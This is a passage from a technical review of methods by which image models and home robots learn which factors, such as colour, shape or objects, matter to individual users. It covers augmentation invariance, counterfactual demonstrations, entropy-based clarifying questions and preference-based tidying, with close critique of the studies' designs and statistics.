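The vector that Chavhan and colleagues fitted for flowers in 2023 had entries of 100% for spatial changes and 96% for appearance changes, close to full invariance to both. This is surprising, because the appearance entry should have been low if flowers need colour. Together with the standard recipe's good flower score, this result suggests that colour shifts help for some reason other than making the network ignore colour.

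Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Dropout* that researchers who wanted a colour-blind network could turn every picture grey, but avoid doing so because many tasks need colour. On their account, an alteration makes an easy feature unreliable some of the time, so the network has to learn other features as well. Colour shifts could therefore make it learn the shape of a petal while leaving it some information about colour.

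Tamkin and colleagues tested the idea on photographs with digits drawn over them, using a second network that learned to make the matching as hard as possible. Its alterations often obscured the digits, but an output layer still read them with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 86.7% after the standard alterations. Accuracy in recognising the photographs behind the digits was 69.3%, compared with 58.8%. When letters replaced the digits, the standard alterations did slightly better on the photographs. Tamkin and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up the learning of the others.

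Alterations also make a dataset larger and more varied. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, separated this effect from invariance by giving every copy of a photograph the same colour shift. This kept the training pictures as varied as before but no longer trained the network to match copies that differed in colour. ImageNet accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with the standard recipe after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but only 0.4 points lower after training on 142 million. A network trained on the largest dataset with no colour changes, only fixed-scale crops and randomly hidden patches, reached 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for the standard recipe.

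This weakens the case for building colour-blindness into a general image model, since a team with enough photographs loses very little by leaving colours unaltered in training. In a smaller set of runs, dropping the hand-designed alterations raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1% but lowered it on company logos from 80.1% to 76.9%. Moutakanni and colleagues studied only one training method, DINOv2, and found that the alterations still help when training is short or data are scarce. Robot teams often have little data, such as a hundred demonstrations of a task.

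### Setting invariances with examples or words

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to adjust a network without fitting anything for the new task. In *In-Context Symmetries*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a network that reads a few pairs of pictures before it processes a new one. Each pair shows an object before and after a change, and includes the exact size of the change. With no pairs, colour could be predicted from the network's output with an R² of 0.908. This fell to 0.664 after two pairs that demonstrated rotation and to 0.037 after 14, while rotation stayed as predictable as before. Fourteen pairs that demonstrated colour had the opposite effect, though rotation remained partly predictable, with an R² of 0.389. The flexibility came with lower accuracy in recognising objects, at 80.4% compared with 85.3% for an ordinary contrastive network. An ordinary user couldn't supply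 exact angles, but software could generate the pairs once the relevant factor was specified.

In *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026), the user names a criterion and a language model writes descriptive text for it, which for colour might be a list of colour names. The software then keeps only the part of a picture's embedding that lies along the directions of that text. Because this works on a finished embedding, it can't recover anything the image network has already dropped. This limit matters for colour, because *FocalLens* (2025) found that CLIP, a popular model trained on pictures and captions, separates shapes much better than colours. In its test of colours and shapes, networks that received an instruction while they processed the picture improved on CLIP by more than ten points on average.

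In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) also fed the words in early. They inserted small layers into a frozen DINOv2 so that a written prompt could influence the processing at several depths. They then added small objects such as a fruit bowl to photographs of kitchens and other scenes, and tested whether the network could find another picture of the same type of scene with the same object. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. DINOv2 was right 43.7% of the time without a prompt and 96.0% with one that named the object. Adding text to CLIP's finished embeddings made almost no difference. On a harder test with unaltered photographs, the prompted network's first choice was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 alone.

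The original problem persists in specialised fields. *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026) treats it as a current difficulty in medical imaging and gives less weight to altered copies that the model rates as unreliable.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A task assigns labels to pictures and a person's reward assigns scores to them, so both are functions of the same inputs. Information that the network discards can't be used to predict either one, whether it matters to a botanist's labels or to Omar's taste in mugs. To that extent, the experiments on tasks are direct evidence about people's rewards.

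The remedies, however, need labels. The iNaturalist collection has about 268,000 labelled photographs, while a robot's owner might be willing to answer only 20 questions.

Choosing the vector needn't take many answers. Chavhan and colleagues trained their version with five separate alterations on 26 settings, and five perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers could in principle pick out one of them. Fitting the output layer takes more, because ResNet-50, the type of network they used, typically produces 2,048 numbers per picture, and scoring pictures requires a weight for each.

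Their own theory shows how much the number of labels matters. They proved an upper limit on the error a fitted model will make on new examples, and one of the terms in it is

3M √( ln(|I|/δ) / (2n) )

where M is the largest possible loss, |I| is the number of available settings, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With M = 1, 32 settings and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.05 for 10,000 labels. For 20 labels it is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is empty.

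Such guarantees are pessimistic, and results in practice look better. In one of the 2023 tests, the system had to tell five kinds of flower apart after seeing five labelled pictures of each. The adjustable network got 88.7% right and the standard one 76.4%. A person might provide 25 labels, but the labels in the test were correct and evenly spread over the five kinds. A person's choices are noisy and may come from a kitchen where the colour of the mugs hardly varies. The character experiment is another reason for caution, since 70 labels left the rotation entry well short of its correct value.

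The comparison also fails for factors the designer never thought of, because the vector has entries only for alterations chosen before training, such as cropping, blur and colour. Omar can use the colour entry, but Ines has no entry for the rug where her dog sleeps. If a factor has an entry and the user can say whether it matters, the user could set that entry directly and keep the labels for the output layer.

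## Asking users whether a changed object should matter

A user can say whether a factor matters in one answer, while learning this from labelled examples can take dozens of them. Choosing what to ask is difficult because a kitchen has hundreds of factors and few people would answer questions about all of them. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng and colleagues use the robot's failures to choose the question.

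In the paper's example, a robot learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. At home, its owner asks for "my mug", which is glass, and the robot crashes. If the owner thinks of the glass mug as another mug, and it is about the size and shape of the ceramic ones, the robot can reuse movements it already knows. But another owner might call the glass object a cup, and for that person the material is part of the request.

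The owner knows what they want but usually not why the robot failed. Someone who sees the robot hit the coffee table may blame the table, or the spot where the mug stood, and never think of the glass. So in this method, software finds the factor that caused the failure, and the owner decides whether that factor should matter.

### From a failed run to a question

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it succeeded.
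2. If it failed, the user gives one demonstration in the same scene.
3. The software edits the picture of the scene and runs the unchanged policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration.
4. The user sees the failed run and the run in the edited scene, and says whether the changed factor should matter.
5. If the answer is no, the software augments the demonstration by varying that factor. It then fine-tunes the policy, meaning that it continues the training, on the demonstration and its copies.

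The run in the edited scene is a *counterfactual demonstration*. It shows what the robot would have done if one factor had been different, for example if the mug had been ceramic. The software needs the user's demonstration because the robot has no successful run of its own in this scene to compare against.

To state the search exactly, describe the scene by a list x of factor values, such as each object's colour and shape, and let x′ be the list after editing. The software looks for the x′ that solves

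minimise Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ]  subject to  |aₜ(x′) − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

The sum counts the factors that differ between the two lists. aₜ(x′) is the policy's action at step t in the edited scene, aₜʰ is the user's action at the same step, and ε is the allowed mismatch. The software doesn't need a record of which mugs the factory used, because it only has to run the policy and observe its actions. If no edit produces a match, the cause isn't among the listed factors, and the software has nothing to ask the user about.

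### How much training data one answer yields

Suppose the list has four mug colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and three shapes (straight, round and tapered), and the factory used only red mugs, in all three shapes. Ruth's mug is blue and tapered, and the robot misses it. She steers the arm to the mug once. The software can change one factor in five ways, to any of three other colours or two other shapes. Of these, only the red tapered mug makes the policy's actions match hers, so the software doesn't have to try the six versions that change both factors.

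Ruth says that colour shouldn't matter, so the software repaints the mug in her demonstration red, green and yellow, which gives three new examples. If she had dismissed both colour and shape, her demonstration could have become 12 (4 colours × 3 shapes). The largest test environment has objects in 81 colours and 29 shapes. Dismissing colour there gives 80 new examples, and dismissing both gives 2,348. MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* quotes Peng on the aim: "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs."

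Omar has the same robot and sees the same failure, but he says that colour matters. The software then adds no copies and fine-tunes on his one demonstration. This keeps the robot from learning to ignore colour, but does little to teach it that a red mug is wrong, because his demonstration includes no red mug. Users who care about a factor therefore get much less training data from their answer than users who don't.

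Reusing the same arm movements in every copy is fine when colour changes, but not always when shape does. Ruth may not care about her mug's shape, but a wide mug still needs a different grip from a narrow one. The question is therefore whether the factor should change what the robot does, which is slightly different from whether the user cares about it. Shape probably made little difference to the movement in the simulated arm tests, where each action was a whole pick-and-place move, but it often would with a real gripper.

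### Can people answer the question?

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In 2D Navigation, an agent crosses an empty square to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, and the key, door and goal can each change colour. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on top of another, and both colour and shape vary. The policies for the first two environments each learned from 10 demonstrations with fixed colours.

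The test tasks then changed an object's appearance, added a new object, or made a change that the list didn't cover, such as putting the goal in another corner. For the first two kinds of change, the instruction made the change irrelevant in half of the tasks and relevant in the other half.

A pilot study tested whether people needed the counterfactuals. Five people each saw five VIMA tasks and picked the factors that mattered, without help. None of them did better than chance. Two picked too many factors. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two shapes mattered, but they also picked the colours because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three picked too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the pan's colour but not its shape, since it didn't occur to them that something other than a pan might be there. The sample is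 very small, but the second mistake suggests that giving users a list of factors to tick is risky, because people judge by the scene in front of them and may miss factors that matter only in scenes they haven't seen.

The main study had 20 participants, about 10% of whom had worked with machine learning. Each did 12 tasks, for 240 responses in total. In each task, the participant watched a failed run, named the factor they thought had caused the failure, and said whether that factor should matter for the stated goal. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again. Counterfactuals made people significantly more accurate at naming the factor in all three environments (p < .001). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most colours and shapes.

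Some of that improvement comes from the design of the study. Participants always saw the counterfactual second, so they had already considered the task once before giving the answer that counted in its favour. The counterfactual also displays the solution. If the only difference between two clips is that a block is blue in one and red in the other, people can name colour as the cause just by comparing them. The method is meant to display the cause, so this is no objection to using it, but the result shows little more than that people can read the clips.

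The search also used demonstrations from an ideal demonstrator instead of the participants. A hesitant or clumsy demonstration from a real user might not match the policy's actions under any edit, and the software would then have no question to ask.

Whether people notice that a factor does matter is more important for Omar. When the goal depended on the changed factor, participants rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those on matching tasks where the factor was irrelevant, so they weren't approving everything. In eight of each person's 12 tasks, the factor could be relevant or irrelevant depending on the goal, and it was relevant in half of those. The 79% is therefore based on about 80 answers, with a margin of error of at least nine percentage points. In the other 21% of cases, people approved a change that their own instruction ruled out,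 and the method would then have trained the robot to ignore it.

### Does the answer make a better robot?

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which factors to vary in the copies:

- at random, with no human feedback
- from people's answers after watching only the failed run
- from people's answers after also seeing the counterfactual
- from perfect feedback, which always names the right factor

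The fine-tuned policy performed better when the feedback was more accurate. Random choice is a weak baseline in VIMA because most of what it varies is irrelevant. Two objects with 2,349 possible appearances each have about 5.5 million combinations.

However, Peng and colleagues trained the robots on simulated feedback rather than training one for each participant on that person's answers. They calculated the share of correct answers in each environment and gave the simulated user the same accuracy. If people were right 80% of the time, the software varied the right factor 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average benefit of feedback with a given accuracy, but it can't show whether a robot adapts to one person and then to another.

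The comparison also covered only tasks in which the changed factor was irrelevant. It therefore measured the benefit of correctly dismissing a factor but not the harm of wrongly dismissing one, such as when a robot has learned to ignore colour and its user asks for the blue object. People make that mistake about a fifth of the time, and it sometimes does far more harm than asking a question helps, so the overall benefit is probably smaller than these results suggest.

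### Preferences that experimenters hand out

The experimenters in this study gave participants a goal, such as going to the blue object, and marked their answers against it. This is an *assigned preference*, because the participants didn't choose the goal themselves. When two participants disagreed about the same task, one of them had made a mistake, whereas Ruth and Omar can disagree about colour and both be right. So the 79% measures how well people apply a goal they have been given. The experiments don't test the paper's starting claim that users want different things.

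Assigned preferences are common in this field because they provide a correct answer to score against. In their 2024 mushroom study, Peng and colleagues taught participants to calculate each mushroom's tastiness from a formula before choosing between mushrooms. *CRED* (2026) told people that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so, and chose its instructions to define a true reward. The researchers could therefore report that the reward they learned for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants watched three robot movements that were good under the reward they were supposed to adopt, then answered 10 questions as if that reward were their own.

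Two older studies relied on participants' own preferences. One of them, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), asked 10 students how a car should drive. The researchers learned two reward functions for each student, one from simple comparisons and one from comparisons with added questions about features. They couldn't observe a student's true preferences directly, so they showed each student the driving that the two reward functions produced in 10 new situations and asked which was better. The answers show which method a student prefers, but both reward functions could still be some way from what the student wants.

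*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) found that people's driving preferences were very similar, apart from two users who seemed to want a more aggressive style. In a game of throwing a ball at two baskets, the participants fell into four groups. One group wanted the green basket but thought the other basket was better than a miss. A study that assigned preferences to participants could not have found these groups. People may agree more on tasks with established norms, like driving.

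Researchers can also test how well a method captures each person's tastes without knowing the true reward. They hold back some of the person's answers and check whether the reward learned from the rest predicts them. People answer inconsistently, which limits how accurate these predictions can be, but asking some questions twice gives an estimate of that limit.

Assigned preferences are still a sensible way to first test an interface, because they show whether people understand the question. If Omar answered for himself, he wouldn't have to memorise that he likes the blue mug, but he may never have considered whether he cares which cupboard the robot takes it from.

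### Indifference or inattention

Direct questions can also help when the robot hasn't failed. Suppose a user demonstrates how to carry coffee across a table, and the cup passes sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that the demonstrations look the same whichever explanation is true.

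Their software measures how much each factor varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in demonstrations from simulated users who did or didn't attend to that factor. It then names the factor that seems neglected, with a sentence like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the factor. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far. These changes are small, and the gain appeared only when the software gave the named factor extra weight in learning from the demonstrations. When the software used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

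Participants' accounts of what they had concentrated on are more informative. Nearly all emphasised the right factor after hearing the explanation, but they often emphasised the wrong one after watching the robot move. This fits the 2023 pilot, where people who saw no counterfactual couldn't tell which factors mattered.

Merker and colleagues told every participant to care about all four factors in the task, including the laptop, so the study could not test whether the method separates indifference from inattention. They suggest that a future version should first ask users whether the uncertain factor matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

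In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first removed the factors that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This avoids pointless questions, but it again applies one list to all users. If the model removes mug colour, the robot will never ask Omar about it.

### Marking what matters while teaching

In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues have people point out what matters while they give demonstrations, before the robot has had a chance to fail. They too worry that colour augmentation can confuse a robot whose user cares about colour.

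Their main target is coincidence. Suppose a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup during the demonstrations. If the cup is at position c and the bowl at b = c − 10, then "reach for c" and "reach for b + 10" fit every demonstration equally well. So does any blend of the two,

w·c + (1 − w)(b + 10)

and no number of such demonstrations will determine w. The trouble starts when somebody moves the bowl. If it shifts by 6 cm and w is 0.5, the arm misses the cup by 3 cm.

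In CIVIL, the user sticks small printed markers on the objects whose position matters. While steering the robot arm, the user also names other important objects aloud, for example, "look at the light on the coffee machine". Training then has two phases.

1. An image model finds the marked and named objects in the recorded video, and the software blacks out everything else. The policy learns from these masked pictures, and part of its representation has to encode the markers' positions.
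2. A second network learns to produce the same representation from the full pictures. The finished robot can then work without markers or spoken hints.

The user's marks determine what the representation keeps. In one simulated task, the robot practised picking up a block only from the left and right sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle too, while the other methods did so less than 20% of the time.

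Ten people also taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, and they had five minutes for each teaching method. CIVIL's markers and speech took up some of that time, so people gave about 9 demonstrations on average instead of 11. The robot trained with CIVIL still succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary imitation. Each figure comes from nine test scenes and three training runs, and eight of the ten participants had used robots before, so novices might do less well.

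Dai and colleagues combined the recordings of all ten people and trained shared policies on samples from them. They could do this because everyone taught the same task and was again assigned the same preferences, under which the cup and the coffee machine mattered and the clutter didn't. If the ten people had cared about different things, opposite tastes would have cancelled out in a pooled policy.

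CIVIL also works at the level of whole objects. If Omar marks his blue mug and uses it in every demonstration, the masked pictures still show its colour, but the robot has no way to know whether a red mug would do. The robot could find out by asking the question from 2023, so the two methods could work well together, with markers narrowing the list of objects before the robot asks which of their properties matter. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could remind them during the demonstration.

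### Which of the 2023 limits have eased

The 2023 method needs software that can change one factor in a scene and leave the rest alone. This was easy in the three simulated environments and harder in a real kitchen. Since then, image and video editing have improved enough for robotics teams to use them on real scenes. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's camera images according to written instructions and predicts how much each change will reduce the policy's performance, without running the robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses an edited image as the first frame of a generated video in which the policy acts. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world to check the predictions. Tools like these could produce counterfactual demonstrations for a home robot, as long as the edits change only what was requested.

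An exhaustive search still requires a run of the policy for every possible change. With two objects that each have 81 possible colours and 29 shapes, there are 216 ways to change one factor and 16,144 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues shortened their search by first checking whether an object's presence made any difference, but they also relied on inside information about the order of the objects. Predicting which factors are likely to cause trouble could reduce the number of runs further, because the software could test those factors first.

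The yes-or-no answer also limits what a user can express. A user can say that only blue is acceptable or that any colour is, but not that blue and green are acceptable and red is not. With four colours, eight different sets of acceptable colours include blue, and the method can express two of them. Asking about each remaining colour separately would distinguish all eight sets with three questions, but with 81 colours it would take 80.

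Language can express such sets more easily, and it can also add new factors. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that changes a robot's factors in response to typed corrections. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a factor, widen it to cover all electronics, and drop an irrelevant bowl. The model also writes the code that computes each new factor. Ines could use FLEX to tell the robot about her dog's rug, even if no designer had thought of rugs. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add factors scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

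But the widening step relies on the language model's common sense. It's safe to assume that someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop also wants it kept away from a phone, but much harder to guess whether Omar, who rejected a red mug, would also reject a red bowl. FLEX reports that the approach handles widely shared preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Its study was unlikely to expose this problem because the experimenters assigned the 12 participants preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

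## Inferring what a user cares about from detours and tidying

Users often show what they care about without being asked. Suppose Ines steers the robot across the living room to throw away a can. On Monday she steers it straight over a shirt on the floor, and on Tuesday she steers it around a power drill. Her instruction was the same both times and mentioned neither object, but the detour suggests that the drill mattered to her. A language model can propose reasons for the detour because its training text contains many reasons to avoid drills.

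*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method, PLGA, for working out which objects a robot should take into account.

### A detour that the instruction doesn't explain

PLGA builds on an earlier method that filters the robot's camera image by the instruction alone. For "throw away the can", a language model picks out the can and the bin as relevant, and the software hides everything else. The shirt and the drill disappear, so Monday's and Tuesday's scenes look the same. Ines still took different routes, so the filter probably removed something she cares about.

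The software searches the demonstrations for pairs like this. Let τ and τ′ be two recorded runs, s and s′ the scenes they started from, ℓ the instruction, and f(s, ℓ) the filtered scene. A pair counts as evidence of a hidden preference if

‖τ − τ′‖² > κ  and  f(s, ℓ) = f(s′, ℓ)

The runs must differ by more than κ, which was 0.2 in the simulations, and the filtered scenes must be identical. If the bin had been somewhere else on Tuesday, the filtered scenes would have differed, and the bin's new position could explain the new route.

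Comparing two scenes also leaves fewer possible explanations. In a room with 20 objects, a person could care about any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of them. If the two scenes differ only in the shirt and the drill, the language model has far fewer combinations to consider.

PLGA then works like this:

1. The software lists what the two scenes have in common and what appears in only one of them.
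2. It tells GPT-4, the language model in these experiments, that the user took different paths, and asks for the most likely preferences behind this. GPT-4 gives each one a score, and the scores add up to 1.
3. If one preference clearly leads, the software adopts it. Otherwise the robot asks the user to describe the preference in words.
4. GPT-4 goes through the objects again, this time with the preference included in the prompt, and marks each as relevant or not. The software turns the answers into a *relevance mask*, which has a 1 for every pixel of a relevant object and a 0 everywhere else.
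5. The policy trains on the masks.

The mask lets the robot apply what it learned from one detour to objects it has never encountered. If the preference is "avoid electronics", the mask has ones for a laptop, as it did for the drill, and zeros for trousers, as it did for the shirt. A policy trained only on drills and shirts can then steer the robot around the laptop and over the trousers.

The software gives GPT-4 no information about the paths except that they differed. That is consistent with Ines having gone over to the drill to pick it up. Peng and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the paths themselves, which would also show how far someone stays from an obstacle.

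### Deciding when to ask

PLGA uses *entropy* to decide whether the guesses are too uncertain to act on. Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the score of guess i. It is 0 when one guess has the whole score, and it reaches its maximum of ln k when k guesses are equally likely. The robot asks the user if H is 1.0 or more. Here are two made-up sets of guesses:

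| Why Ines went round the drill | Score | Why Omar took that mug | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She avoids electronics | 0.90 | He likes blue | 0.30 |
| She avoids sharp objects | 0.05 | He wants a large mug | 0.25 |
| She avoids heavy objects | 0.05 | He likes the handle | 0.25 |
| | | It was a present | 0.20 |
| **Entropy** | **0.39** | **Entropy** | **1.38** |

For Ines, the sum is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or 0.39 after rounding, so the robot adopts "avoid electronics". For Omar it is 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.32 = 1.38, so the robot asks him.

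With a fixed threshold, whether the robot asks can depend on the base of the logarithm. Two equally likely guesses have an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms, the maximum for two guesses, so the robot wouldn't ask. In base 2, the same guesses have an entropy of 1.0, so it would ask. Dividing H by ln k fixes this, because the result always runs from 0 to 1. Ines's guesses then score 0.36 and Omar's 0.99.

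Peng and colleagues chose the entropy threshold of 1.0 by comparing scenarios where most people would want the same thing with scenarios that depend on personal taste, such as someone's favourite food. Entropy was significantly higher for the personal ones (p = 0.005). But they picked the threshold after seeing these results, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work on new scenarios.

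A bigger problem is that a language model can be confident and wrong. Suppose Ines steers the robot round the rug where her dog sleeps, and the rug is the only difference between two scenes. GPT-4 might score "keep the rug clean" at 0.9. The entropy is low, so the robot doesn't ask Ines for her reason. It then avoids every rug in the house, but if the dog moves to the bare floor by the heater, the robot drives straight at it. Entropy only measures disagreement among the guesses on the list, so it can be low even when the real reason is missing.

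Recent tests suggest that this is a common problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied three models that followed a partner's instructions to place pieces. The models asked more questions when their own entropy was higher, but entropy was a poor guide to their mistakes. In a random pair of one wrong and one right placement, the wrong one had the higher entropy only 55% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, while chance would give 50%. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for asking clarifying questions in chat, adds a separate check on whether a request is complete, because some requests get consistent answers even though they lack essential information.

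The scores may also be unreliable. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) tried to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next word when it predicts a user's preferences. These were usually extremely high, even when the prediction was wrong. The paper got better results by asking for a rating from 0 to 10, such as how much the user would enjoy a book, and averaging over the possible ratings. PLGA avoids next-word probabilities by asking for written scores, but those can be overconfident too. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) asked a language model for plausible ranges for people's preferences, and had to widen the ranges about 16-fold to make them useful for learning.

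### Shared preferences and personal ones

PLGA has the same limit as FLEX. A language model can often guess preferences that most people share, such as keeping a robot arm away from a hot stove, but not personal ones, such as someone's favourite food. PLGA is meant to ask the user about those.

Peng and colleagues tested the guessing on nine preferences that they assumed most people share, using a simulated robot arm:

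- **Picking up:** a ripe tomato, a container for food, or a bowl for dry cereal
- **Putting down:** on something that isn't electronic, on a stable surface, or in the right bin
- **Sweeping:** with different treatment for hot objects, sharp objects, and objects such as a rug that the arm can sweep across

Each scenario had 20 demonstrations from a program that acted on the preference, and half of them included the feature that mattered, such as a hot stove. PLGA tended to do better than the earlier filter and than a policy trained on the raw pictures and the instruction, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Some of the results varied a lot, and each test used only five scenes. Still, if PLGA made no difference, nine tests at the 5% level would produce about 0.45 significant results on average, so luck is unlikely to explain all four.

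To test personal preferences, 12 people were given descriptions of everyday situations, such as having guests for dinner. In one condition, they said in their own words what they wanted a robot to take into account, and in another they picked the relevant features from a full list. They found that describing the preference in words took much less effort and was less frustrating, and they didn't feel that they had done a worse job.

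The robot also did better with these descriptions than without them. The next best method was the earlier filter, which ignores preferences, so having GPT-4 guess a user's preferences worked no better than leaving them out.

Unlike the studies with assigned preferences, this one let people decide what mattered in each situation, and it treated the features they had picked from the list as the correct answers. That is reasonable, but people can be bad at picking from lists, as the 2023 pilot study on failed robot runs suggested. The 12-person study also asked every participant in every situation, so it tested whether their answers helped, not whether entropy picks the right moment to ask.

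Peng and colleagues also tried PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person demonstrated two tasks by steering the robot. In the first, Spot walked over a shirt but round a drill, and later faced a laptop and a pair of trousers. In the second, it put a can in the recycling bin if there was one and in the ordinary bin if not, and later had to do the same with a water bottle. They report that Spot completed both tasks consistently and avoided the laptop, but give no success rates. The trials therefore show that the method can run on a real robot, but not how reliable it is. Most failures happened because the image software found an object but couldn't describe it properly.

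### From a few examples to a rule for tidying

The places where people keep their things also reveal preferences. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a wheeled robot that picks objects up off the floor and puts them where a particular user wants them. The user types a few examples, such as:

- yellow shirt: drawer
- white socks: drawer
- dark purple shirt: closet
- black shirt: closet

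A language model summarises these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applies it to new clothes. The summary also makes the robot's vision easier, because the image model CLIP only has to distinguish light clothes from dark ones. CLIP recognised 95.5% of objects when it chose among the categories in the summary, but 52.3% when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests.

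Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios set in four types of room. Each scenario had two to five places to put things and two examples for each place. The language model then had to place objects that weren't among the examples:

| What the language model worked from | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
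| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

Guessing at random would get roughly 30% right, so common sense is useful but far from enough. The gap between 78.5% and 91.2% is more surprising, because the language model had the same examples both times. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model without a summary put a white shirt in the closet and black socks in the drawer, just as it had with no examples. The user's example of a yellow shirt in the drawer was evidence against this. Writing the rule down first seems to make the model rely more on the user's examples and less on the usual way of sorting clothes.

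TidyBot was least accurate, at 85.6%, when the rule depended on an attribute such as material, compared with 91.0% for ordinary categories such as clothes and toys. The most common mistake was a summary that only listed the examples and so didn't cover new objects.

Wu and colleagues tested the real robot in eight scenarios, three times each, with ten objects per run. The robot put away 85.0% of the 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the camera had located, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. But the researchers had written the preferences themselves as neat rules, and preferences in real households are less orderly.

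### Examples that fit more than one rule

Suppose Omar puts a white sock in the drawer and a black shirt in the closet. He may be sorting by colour or by type, and both rules fit. If clothes are either white or black and either socks or shirts, there are four kinds of garment and 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them between the two places. Omar's two examples rule out 12 of these and leave four:

| Garment | By colour | By type | Only black shirts in the closet | Only white socks in the drawer |
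|---|---|---|---|---|
| White sock | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Black shirt | closet | closet | closet | closet |
| White shirt | drawer | closet | drawer | closet |
| Black sock | closet | drawer | drawer | closet |

Watching Omar put away more white socks and black shirts won't show whether he sorts by colour or by type. A white shirt separates these rules, because it goes in the drawer if he sorts by colour and in the closet if he sorts by type. If he puts it in the drawer, the colour rule and one other still fit, and where he puts a black sock will show which one he uses.

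The four examples in Wu and colleagues' own illustration leave the same gap. Because they include no dark socks, they fit both "light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet" and "only dark shirts in the closet". The language model made a sensible guess by choosing the first rule, which is simpler.

In tidying, colour is signal for someone who sorts by colour and nuisance for someone who sorts by type, and their first few examples can be identical. A robot could find out which rule someone uses with one question, by holding up a white shirt and asking where it goes. But if it uses entropy to decide when to ask, it might not ask, because a language model may treat sorting by type as so normal that it gives the other rules almost no weight.

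### Tidying by real people

The main successor to TidyBot's benchmark uses arrangements made by real people. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) had 72 people put away household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets and other storage. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same space. A method is given five of these arrangements, plus any objects already in place in the sixth, and predicts where the person put the rest.

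In a comparison of fridge arrangements, people were less consistent than the written rules of earlier benchmarks and differed more from one another. Some of this inconsistency is indifference. When all the shelves are alike, someone may want the mugs together but not care whether they go on the left or right shelf. The choice of shelf is then nuisance, and the grouping is signal. A method that allows only one correct place for each object would miss this, so Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM uses a language model to write rules for each arrangement and merge them into a list that allows several places per object.

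ContextSortLM matched the person's own placement 59% of the time, compared with 44% for a version of TidyBot that saw only one of the five earlier arrangements and 53% for a version of APRICOT that did not ask its usual questions about unclear preferences. The APRICOT version's written summaries tended to overgeneralise and put too many similar objects together.

These scores are much lower than TidyBot's 91.2% on its own benchmark, but the tests are very different. Exact-match scoring also understates how well the methods do, because it counts one of two shelves as wrong even if the person would be happy with the peanut butter on either. When 108 online raters judged some of the arrangements, they accepted most small variations.

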